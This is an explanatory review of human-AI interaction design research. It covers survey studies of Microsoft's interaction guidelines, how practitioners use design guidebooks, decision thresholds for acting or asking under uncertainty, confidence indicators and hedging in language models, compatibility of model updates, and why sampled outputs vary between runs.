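| 6 | Showed varied people in image searches for CEOs and doctors | 94% | Trust, 0.30 |
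| 7 | Had a button for requesting slide designs | 97% | Productivity, 0.23 |
| 8 | Had a button for hiding slide designs | 92% | Control, 0.23 |
| 9 | Let users change a suggested slide layout | 93% | Control, 0.32 |
| 10 | Offered several words when unsure what the user was typing | 94% | Control, 0.20 |
| 11 | Made an explanation of its suggested charts available | 98% | Performance, 0.15 |
| 12 | Listed recent files when the user attached one to an email | 87% | Usefulness, 0.02 |
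| 13 | Adapted slide designs to the user's past choices | 82% | Usefulness, 0.17 |
| 14 | Changed part of a menu instead of all of it | 81% | Control, 0.09 |
| 15 | Let users give feedback on suggested charts | 91% | Small on most measures |
| 17 | Let users mark contacts as always important | 89% | Control, 0.10 |
| 18 | Announced changes in how it sorted email | 90% | Security, 0.04 |

The largest of these effects, 0.32, was for Guideline 9, on correcting the system. Whether users could change a suggested layout accounted for about a third of the variation in how much control people expected to feel. Guideline 4, on relevant information, had the weakest effects, all below 0.02, and on a few measures the product that broke the guideline did slightly better. Guideline 1 had a few small effects, but none was statistically significant, even though most people preferred the compliant product.

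Li and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare guidelines, because each survey described a different feature. The violations also differed in severity. A slide program that forbids any change to a suggested layout is extreme, while a dictionary that always shows its standard list of definitions is ordinary. The figures therefore don't show that corrections matter more than relevance in general.

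In seven of the surveys (Guidelines 7, 8, 9, 11, 15, 17 and 18), the compliant product was essentially the other one with something added, such as a button, a setting or a notice. The addition had no price and took up no screen space, so readers had little reason to turn it down, and at least 89% chose it in each survey. Support tended to be weaker when following the guideline also took something away, such as a full list of definitions or immediate notifications. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys described different products. But designers can rarely add a control without giving something up, and the surveys provide little help in deciding which control to leave out.

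### Why some people chose the other product

Most of the 139 people who chose the product that broke a guideline had understandable reasons. For Guideline 4, 26 of 66 participants preferred the standard list of acronyms. Eleven found the tailored definitions too limiting, and one wrote, "I would prefer to see all of the possible definitions". Six worried about errors or did not trust the product to choose for them. Another four were concerned about privacy. One of them handled sensitive personal information at work and feared that the product would draw on other software and browsing history.

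Privacy came up in several other surveys. Three people didn't want an email program to work out when they were busy, and others objected to a program that kept track of their recent files. Even the presentation coach lost three supporters, who didn't want it to record them. Both versions of the coach listened to the speaker, but the compliant version listed what it listened for, which may have made the recording more obvious. Li and colleagues suggest combining guidelines that rely on personal data with Guideline 17, so users can decide what the system collects.

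People also disagreed about what gives them control. Many felt more in control when the email program held back notifications for them, while five chose the other program because they wanted to decide for themselves. 13 of the 18 people who rejected the polite writing assistant liked the blunt one, which told users that they had made a mistake. Some trusted it more because they took its bluntness as a sign of confidence, even though both assistants made mistakes equally often.

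### Good design and poor models

Li and colleagues had expected that following a guideline might reduce the effect of a poor model, but they found very little sign of this. Their appendix reports 208 tests for such an interaction, covering 13 measures for each of 16 guidelines. Six were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the roughly ten expected by chance alone. The six concerned Guidelines 11, 13 and 15, and only the two for Guideline 13, on learning from the user, met the researchers' own threshold for even a small effect.

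The surveys show only that people who read about these products preferred the version that followed the guidelines, whether the product was described as performing well or poorly. They can't establish that following the guidelines helps equally whatever the quality of the model, because the descriptions of good and poor performance differed by only a few words at the end. Li and colleagues suspect that this difference was too weak, and that reading about occasional mistakes is no substitute for the frustration of experiencing them. If the guidelines do help equally, designers can apply them without waiting for the model to improve, and a good interface makes an unreliable product more attractive by about as much as it does a reliable one.

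The result for Guideline 11 shows that a survey that counts more trust as an improvement cannot establish whether the product deserves that trust. All but one of the 65 participants preferred the spreadsheet program that offered an explanation of its suggested charts, and they trusted it more, although they read only that an explanation was available and never saw one. The difference in trust was somewhat greater among people who had read that the program worked well only sometimes, but this was one of the six doubtful interactions. Li and colleagues call the result a potential pitfall, because an uninformative explanation might also raise trust and lead people to accept outputs they should question.

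The participants were also not typical of the public. Two thirds had some background in computing, 82% supported the development of AI, and nearly all had used similar software. The researchers chose productivity programs with moderate stakes because they thought that the effects might be unnoticeable in a music recommender, and that experts should evaluate products such as medical software and autonomous vehicles. Nobody in the surveys used a product, made a decision with it or suffered from its mistakes, and the measure called "expectation of harm" covers only what readers imagined. The 2019 study did not measure decisions or harm either, so neither it nor the surveys can show, for example, whether a loan officer would wrongly refuse fewer applicants with a product that followed all 18 guidelines.

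### Who benefits

An average can hide that a design helps some people and not others. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the data from Li and colleagues' surveys to look for such differences, so it is not an independent test. It covers 1,016 of the 1,043 participants because the other 27 failed an attention check in an additional questionnaire.

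The questionnaire comes from GenderMag, a method for finding software features that suit some users worse than others. It measures five things: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motives for using technology, how people gather information, and how they learn new software. For instance, someone who avoids new apps until others have tested them counts as more risk-averse. Anderson and colleagues split the participants in each survey at the median score, then checked whether each half rated the compliant product significantly better. They used ten of the original measures, which gave 160 comparisons across the 16 guidelines.

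| Result by attitude to risk | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups rated the compliant product higher | 75 |
| Only risk-tolerant people rated it higher | 27 |
| Only risk-averse people rated it higher | 13 |
| Neither group's ratings changed significantly | 44 |
| Risk-tolerant people rated it lower | 1 |

Following a guideline improved ratings for at least one group in 115 comparisons and lowered them in only one. When only one group benefited, it was the people already comfortable with risk about twice as often as the other group. These counts come from significance tests that were not corrected for the large number of comparisons, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

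Anderson and colleagues found the broadest gains for Guidelines 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15, and concluded that all five give users more control. This fits the guidelines on requesting, dismissing and correcting a service better than it fits Guideline 6, because an image search that shows female doctors gives users a better choice of results but no new way to control the system.

The two groups also valued the same feature for different reasons. Most people in both groups wanted a button that hides unwanted slide designs. Eight of the 26 risk-averse participants in that survey said it gave them more control over the quality of their work. Nine of the 35 risk-tolerant participants mentioned being annoyed or frustrated without it, compared with only one risk-averse participant. A team that heard only from risk-tolerant users might treat the button as a minor convenience.

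A guideline can help both groups and still leave a gap between them. An earlier version of the analysis, *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021), compared the groups with each other and found 33 significant differences, some with the compliant products and some with the others. In 30 of them, risk-averse people gave the lower rating. In 16 of the 33, both groups rated the compliant product higher, but it also opened a gap between them. For the acronym feature, risk-averse people rated both versions lower than the other group did on six measures. Following Guideline 4 did nothing to close that gap, perhaps partly because of privacy concerns.

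### How teams use the guidance

Survey preferences don't show whether a guideline changes how anyone designs. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used Google's guidebook, most of them designers, user researchers or product managers. They came from 23 teams in 14 organisations, and 16 of the 31 worked at Google. Their products included tools for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and code completion.

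The participants described using the guidebook for design decisions, which the researchers had expected to hear about most, but also to change how their colleagues thought. Some taught themselves from it before working with AI for the first time. One presented its lessons to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and others built internal courses around its chapters. One ran a workshop for engineers and data scientists on making features more human-centred, and valued the workshop regardless of what the exercises produced.

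Teams also used the guidebook to find out where they disagreed. A designer working on medical diagnosis had colleagues separately write down who the product was for, how those people would use it and what they would gain. Their answers differed, and the team could discuss them. Another participant said a shared vocabulary was one of the guidebook's main benefits, because colleagues had been using the same terms for different things.

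Practitioners also used the guidelines to persuade others. One product manager explained that a recommendation tied to a published principle is more persuasive than a personal opinion. User researchers cited the guidebook when data scientists asked whether findings from a handful of interviews would apply more widely. This is a sensible use of accumulated experience, but it can make advice sound better tested than it is. Yildirim and colleagues report that participants often saw a positive effect on their products, but several did not know how to measure it. One wanted to know how other teams decide what is good enough to launch.

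The chapter on explanations and trust came up most often, and the one on data least. Most participants worked with models that others had already trained, and of the 20 who did not lead a team or product, only three had helped collect the initial training data. Google's most distinctive advice, on training and data, therefore seems to have reached few of the people in this study. Engineers and data scientists might have answered differently, but the researchers could not recruit any.

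Many of the problems participants described began before there was a design to improve. At one company, a data science team was trying to predict when a search had loaded all its relevant results, but user research then showed that people cared only about the first three. Several participants recalled cancelled or failed projects and wished they had spent longer defining the problem. Some teams used the guidebook's chapter and worksheets on users' needs for this, but participants wanted help with an earlier step, finding a problem that machine learning could usefully solve. Others had little say in this because their projects came "pre-baked with machine learning", as one designer put it.

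Timing was another difficulty. Most participants became aware of serious problems only during testing or after launch, when changes were expensive. Even those who knew the guidance had to compete for time. One researcher's team questioned whether the first version of the product should include explanations, and agreed to include them only after the designers had tested several concepts with users.

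Of the 23 teams, 11 had written their own guidelines, using Google's as a benchmark. General advice left them too much to work out. A designer of medical imaging software wanted examples from medical imaging, not just from medicine. Another designer pointed out that when a request is unclear, a voice assistant should repeat it back to the user, while a chatbot should offer several options. Microsoft's workbook helps a team choose among the 18 guidelines, but the team must still find examples from its own field.

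Some teams had also worked out how to decide how much protection a feature needs. One design lead used a grid that combined the model's confidence and the quality of its data, the risk of false positives and false negatives, and how familiar users were with the system. For a healthcare product with high risk, low confidence and inexperienced users, the team provided plenty of explanations, feedback and controls. Microsoft's 18 guidelines don't include weighing these factors together.

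All 31 people interviewed had already chosen to use the guidebook, so the interviews can't show how common its use is, or how many designers looked at it but didn't use it. The interviews also rely on what people remembered of their projects. Google funded the work, and two of the researchers had helped to develop the guidance.

In a field study published in 2026, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues followed three teams that were building AI products and using GenderMag to inspect them. The teams found 83 instances of six types of problem that occur only in AI products and put some users at a disadvantage, and their fixes covered 47 of these instances. The study also produced a version of GenderMag for AI, which was especially effective at detecting problems that arise when users may not believe the AI's output. The study is evidence for structured inspection by product teams rather than for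 the 18 guidelines, and the number of fixes doesn't show how much they helped users.

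## What should a product do when the model is unsure?

A program that reads someone's email and adds events to their calendar can't be certain that the user wants a given event. It can add the event, ask first or do nothing. Horvitz worked out a rule for this choice for LookOut, his scheduling assistant. The rule is based on the probability that the user wants the action and on what a right or wrong action is worth to them.

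### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Suppose at first that the program can only act or do nothing. The user either wants the action or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number between zero and one for its value to the user. The choice depends on two differences between these numbers:

- B is the gain from acting rightly. When the user wants the action, B is how much better acting is than doing nothing.
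- C is the loss from acting wrongly. When the user doesn't want the action, C is how much worse acting is than doing nothing.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting then gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is better than doing nothing when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

pB > (1 − p)C

p(B + C) > C

p > C/(B + C)

The last expression gives the threshold, which is 0.5 only if a wrong action does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. Designers can also choose a threshold directly, but Horvitz points out that any choice implies a judgement about the utilities. A threshold of 0.9, for example, implies that a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

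Asking the user is a third option, with its own gains and losses. In an invented example, a calendar assistant saves the user 20 seconds when it rightly adds an event and costs them 60 seconds when it wrongly adds one, because they have to find and delete it. If it asks first, the user gains 15 seconds when they want the event and loses 5 when they don't. The average gains in seconds are:

- doing nothing: 0
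- asking: 15p − 5(1 − p) = 20p − 5
- acting: 20p − 60(1 − p) = 80p − 60

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.25. Acting is better than asking when 80p − 60 is greater than 20p − 5, which is when p is above 55/60, or about 0.92. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.92, and act above 0.92.

| Probability that the user wants the event | Gain from asking | Gain from acting | Best choice |
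|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −3 | −52 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 5 | −20 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 11 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 14 | 16 | Act |

If the assistant couldn't ask, it should act whenever p was above 0.75. The option to ask raises that threshold to 0.92, because asking gives most of the benefit with little risk. This depends on the question taking little of the user's time. If asking saved the user only 5 seconds when they wanted the event and wasted 15 when they didn't, it would never be the best choice.

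LookOut used two such thresholds. Its developers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from each user's actions. Users could set both thresholds themselves or enter utilities from which the program calculated them. Horvitz also says the right threshold depends on the situation. It should rise when someone is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window is then more of a nuisance, and fall when someone is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come.

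The timing of an offer of help also matters. Horvitz's team recorded how long people looked at a message before calling up the scheduling service, and found that they took longer over longer messages. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with a longer message.

In Horvitz's version of the rule, p covers only what the user wants, but an assistant can be right that someone wants an appointment and still put it on the wrong day. A designer can instead define p as the probability that the whole action is right. The question to the user then has to include the doubtful part, as in "Add lunch on Thursday at 1 pm?" rather than "Add this to your calendar?", so that the user can notice a wrong date.

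The rule also compares averages for a single user, which suits a calendar tool better than loan decisions. A bank that counted the time its staff saved, but not the harm to applicants it wrongly refused, would set a very low threshold for automatic refusals.

### The cost of poor calibration

These thresholds are only as reliable as the assistant's scores. Suppose the assistant gives a group of cases a score of 0.95, but the user wants the event in only 80% of them. The assistant acts because 0.95 is above the 0.92 threshold, and its developers expect an average gain of 16 seconds. The actual average gain is 80 × 0.8 − 60, or 4 seconds, whereas asking would have gained 20 × 0.8 − 5, or 11 seconds.

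Over 1,000 such cases, the assistant adds 200 unwanted events instead of the expected 50, and saves users nearly two hours less than it would have by asking. The developers might not notice, because users are still slightly better off than without the assistant. If the assistant were right in only 70% of cases, acting would be worse than doing nothing.

Apple tells developers to check that confidence values correspond to the quality of results before using those values, for instance by reviewing results at several thresholds or comparing versions of the app. A team probably needs to repeat this check whenever it replaces the model, since the old threshold may not suit the new model's scores.

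### What the guidelines advise

In the three companies' guidance, Wright and colleagues counted nine statements about confidence and eleven about offering several options. Much of this advice amounts to changing a quantity in Horvitz's rule or giving users the information to apply the rule themselves.

Microsoft's Guideline 2 is to make clear how often a system makes mistakes. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook, gives the example of a plant app that tells users it "categorizes images with 80% confidence on average". Average confidence matches average accuracy only if the model is well calibrated, so stating how many plants the app got right in testing would be safer. Users still can't tell from an accurate average which answers to doubt, because the app might recognise nearly every oak and fail on most ferns.

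A warning about a specific weakness is more useful than a general message to be careful, because people can act on it more easily. In another of Google PAIR's examples, a running app warns people after 6 pm that its route recommendations don't include data on street lights. The warning must also be clear enough to notice. In surveys by Li and colleagues, most people learned nothing from the word "might" about how well a product worked.

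Under Guideline 10, designers should offer several options or a reduced service when the user's goal is unclear. One product in the study by Amershi and colleagues usually showed three or four suggestions instead of completing the user's text automatically. Apple's *Multiple options* recommends a short, varied list that fits on one screen, with the most likely option first. Google PAIR considers such lists especially useful when confidence is low, because they prompt people to use their own judgement.

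Showing several options works when people can recognise the right one. Someone who took a photo knows whether it shows New York or Tokyo, but if an app identifies an unfamiliar plant as "poison oak", "maple" or "blackberry", the person asking can't tell which is right, though they have learned enough not to touch it. A list is also a poor choice for a driver approaching a junction, who has no time to compare routes. Apple suggests selecting the first option by default where this makes sense, so people can proceed without reading the rest, but those who do so don't benefit from the other options.

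A reduced service has to be useful by itself. LookOut's fallback, opening the calendar at roughly the right place, still saved the user some work. A translation app that silently left out difficult sentences would also be providing a reduced service, but it could badly mislead its users.

Guidelines 8 and 9, on dismissing and correcting a service, reduce the loss from a wrong action. Suppose an undo button in the calendar assistant cuts the time lost to an unwanted event from 60 seconds to 10. Acting now gains 30p − 10 seconds on average, and becomes better than asking once p exceeds 0.5 instead of 0.92. A product whose mistakes are quick to correct can therefore do more without asking, even if its model is no better. Horvitz applied the same idea to LookOut's questions, which disappeared if the user ignored them, after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

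Easy correction doesn't help with mistakes that users fail to notice. If the assistant enters the wrong date for an appointment, the user can fix it in seconds, but a user who doesn't check may miss the appointment. Easy correction also doesn't help with actions that users can't take back, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

A product can also withhold results when the model's confidence is low. Apple generally recommends this, especially for suggestions that nobody asked for. Its Photos app shows pictures of a person when face recognition is confident, but asks the user to confirm them first when it is only moderately confident.

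Hiding uncertain results works badly when a missed result does more harm than a false one. If a correct poison oak warning does a hiker 100 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the app should show the warning whenever its probability of being correct is above 1/101, or about 0.01. An app that hid every result below 0.5 would hide most of the warnings worth giving. Users also can't tell a hidden result from no result. If a photo search leaves out doubtful matches, someone may conclude that they have no pictures of their grandfather.

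Apple also advises developers to translate confidence values into something people already understand. A music app can label a song "Because you listen to pop music", which explains the recommendation better than "97% match". For a price forecast, Apple prefers advice such as "Consider waiting for a better price". If the app has to show confidence, it can use categories such as "high chance" and "low chance". Google PAIR is also wary of percentages, because a novice may not know whether 80% is high for the task, and few people would act differently at 85.8% than at 87%.

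However, a reason shows what a result is based on, not how likely it is to be right, and bad recommendations can come with reasons too. The drawback of advice is that the developer has already chosen the threshold for giving it, so "Consider waiting" might mean a 55% or a 95% chance that the fare will fall. A traveller who has to be at a wedding may want to know which, because waiting could cost them far more than it would cost someone planning a holiday. Apple accepts numbers where people expect them, as in weather forecasts, sports statistics and polls, and fare forecasts could reasonably be included.

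### Showing people a confidence score

The largest recent experiment on confidence indicators found small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong.

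Each participant saw one of six versions:

- the answer alone
- a label for high or low confidence under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons and a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

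On average, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They tended to think the answer was more accurate than not even when the indicator showed low confidence, which meant 30% in one version. Percentages produced slightly less trust than simple labels. In many comparisons, people who saw an indicator gave much the same ratings as people who saw none. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to their trust.

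The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to come with high confidence as a right one. The experiment therefore shows how much a confidence indicator sways people, but not whether a well-calibrated one would help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

Among participants who saw some indication of confidence, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by only 0.45 when it was right. Warren and colleagues found the sharpest falls after wrong answers with high confidence, and suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. These falls may be sharper partly because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose. However, an indicator that understates confidence leads people to spend time checking good answers.

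Before the experiment, the team interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact.

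In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources, which give them something to examine besides the model's own confidence rating.

### Putting doubt into words

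A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, with hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". *U-Lens* (2026) suggests that these may be easy to interpret because they resemble the way people talk. A hedge is useful only if it matches the model's real chance of being right and readers understand it as intended.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied both requirements. They gave 23 openly available language models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and compared four measures of confidence:

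- the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, which users normally don't see
- how often the model chose the same option in ten attempts
- the strength of the hedge in its answer, based on how people had interpreted similar wording
- a percentage that the model stated along with its answer

The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated attempts, hedges and finally stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five. A number in a chatbot's answer may therefore look more precise than a phrase but be less reliable. The models were not always overconfident. Some expressed less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, where a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

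The ranking changed in a smaller test without answer options. Hedges did better than internal probabilities, but both did badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for internal probabilities. All the models were small or medium-sized, so these figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Overconfidence is a recurring finding, however. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

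Terranova and colleagues asked ten speakers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence that each hedged answer suggested. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers inferred more confidence from the weakest phrases than the other speakers did, and Japanese speakers inferred less from strong ones. A product that translates its hedges word for word may therefore express a different level of confidence in each language.

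Readers who share a language can also interpret the same hedge differently. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence. Someone who acts only on answers that are more likely right than wrong would act on this one at 70% but not at 30%.

Developers can train a model to use hedges that match its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares models trained to express confidence in words with one trained to give numbers. On three sets of questions, the numerical version scored 0.78 to 0.81 for how faithfully it reported its confidence, and the better of two verbal versions scored 0.76 to 0.78. The difference is small enough that designers can choose the form their users understand better. But a faithful hedge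 reflects only the model's confidence, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer will still word it confidently.

### What readers infer and what they do

Wording affects whether people act on an answer or check it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw difficult geography questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

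People relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. In a separate test on exam-style questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was wrong in about 15% of its strongly worded answers. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer in nearly one in ten cases where the answer is strongly worded. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different questions and the calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often.

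More hedging did not necessarily make people more careful. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, apparently because hedges are so common in the language that people give them less weight. People relied more on plain replies, with no expression of confidence, than on strongly worded ones, so leaving out any mention of uncertainty also affects how much people rely on a reply.

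*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence with the model's. The 301 participants saw answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. With ordinary explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

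Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the information in the models' internal scores about which answers to doubt never reached participants.

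In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers' confidence followed the wording, but longer explanations also made them more confident without making them any better at recognising wrong answers. A product that adds a hedge to a long, fluent explanation may therefore weaken the hedge.

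Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording had matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" for a low-confidence answer. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The team was sorting ratings it had already collected, so no participant used a system that consistently hedged this way.

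Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better answer. Participants in the geography experiment could at least look the answer up, and some products can pass the case to someone better able to judge it.

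## What should a product do when the same request can give different results?

Someone who makes the same request twice and gets two different results may not know which to use. A designer's options depend on why the results differ.

The easiest cause to deal with is an input the user can't see. A search for a film may bring up different showtimes on Friday and Saturday because the search engine also uses the date and the user's location. If the page displays both, the user can see what has changed and correct a wrong location. Chatbots that search the web or read stored files before answering can give different answers for the same reason. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that a second request doesn't really repeat the first if the retrieved material has changed. If the chatbot lists the documents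 it used, users can notice the change.

### Products that learn from their users

Microsoft's Guideline 13, on learning from users, partly conflicts with Guideline 14, on adapting cautiously, because a product that learns also changes. A participant in the study by Amershi and colleagues described a music app that followed both. When the user selected a song, the app updated the list of songs directly below it but left the list above unchanged. A file-storage service could similarly show its suggestions in a separate row and leave the folders where people expect them.

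Following Guideline 16, which is to show users the consequences of their actions, makes later changes less surprising. One social network told people that hiding an advertisement would affect which ones they saw in future. A photo organiser followed Guideline 17, on global controls, by letting users turn on their location history so that it could group pictures by place. Such settings are also useful when people's behaviour doesn't reflect their taste. Someone who plays lullabies to a baby every night may want to stop a music app from learning from those plays, and a single switch is much quicker than rejecting each lullaby the app later recommends.

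### When a better model causes new mistakes

One navigation app followed Guideline 18, on announcing changes, by using small notes for important new features and pop-ups for those that needed the user's attention. That works for new features, but a new model can make different mistakes from the old one even if its features are the same.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes new mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know about them.

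Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 patients, and the doctor checks every prediction for younger patients and catches every mistake in those, but checks none for elderly patients.

| | Mistakes on 800 younger patients | Mistakes on 200 elderly patients | Overall accuracy | Mistakes the doctor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| New model | 0 | 20 | 98% | 20 |

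The model makes 30 fewer mistakes, but the doctor misses 20 more of them than before. She also still reviews 800 predictions that no longer need checking.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the invented example, the old model was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of them, so the score is about 98%. For elderly patients alone, however, the score is 180 out of 200, or 90%. A team that knows which outputs its users tend not to check should calculate the score for those outputs separately.

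To see how updates affect people, the researchers had crowdworkers play a game labelling 150 objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong on all blue squares. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the computer work out the correct answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting would also have earned nothing on average, so players had to learn when to trust Marvin.

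Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better when the update only removed mistakes, for instance by limiting them to small blue squares. When it introduced new mistakes, players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. Their performance stabilised again as they learned the new pattern, but they found out after every object whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back, so would probably take much longer to relearn when to trust the system.

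The researchers also trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old model and 5,000 for the new one. The new models were better at ranking cases by risk, but they made mistakes on between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old models had got right. The increase in training data was probably larger than in most product updates, so these figures may be unusually high.

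Developers can reduce such mistakes during training. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the examples that the old model got right)

If λ is 2, a mistake on one of those examples counts three times as much as a mistake on any other. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by tailoring compatibility to each user, since people rely on a model for different cases. The gains varied widely between users.

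This work dealt with classifiers, which choose from a few labels. Comparing two versions of a language model is harder because each version can give many different answers to the same request. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could equally have come from another. A team therefore has to run each test request many times on both versions to tell whether the update changed anything.

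Even then, the doctor needs to know that the new version is less reliable for elderly patients, not just that the model has improved.

### How sampling produces different answers

A language model can also give different answers when the input, the user and the model are all the same. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, the system goes through four steps:

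1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, based on the text so far.
2. The software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
3. It draws a token at random according to those probabilities.
4. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a customer-service system that has only four options: look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of an option with score z is

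exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all the options)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. The same scores give these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

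The software draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates the case if the number is between 0.637 and 0.839. If it draws 0.70, it escalates the case. At a temperature of 0.5, it would look up the order for the same number.

At a temperature of 1, two runs would choose the same option only about 47% of the time. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so a single different word can lead to quite different answers.

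The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the software produces the same text. Some commercial services let developers set a seed but may promise only their best effort at repeatable results, because the systems behind the service can change.

### Why temperature zero doesn't always help

At a temperature of zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so software usually skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. The same request should then always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

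In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the texts continued to diverge after that.

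The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds that to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Rounding causes variation only when the computer adds numbers in a different order. To save time, a server handles several people's requests in one batch, and the batch's size depends on how busy the server is. The order of additions depends partly on batch size, so other people's requests can slightly alter the scores for yours. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, this usually makes no difference because the highest score stays the highest. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order.

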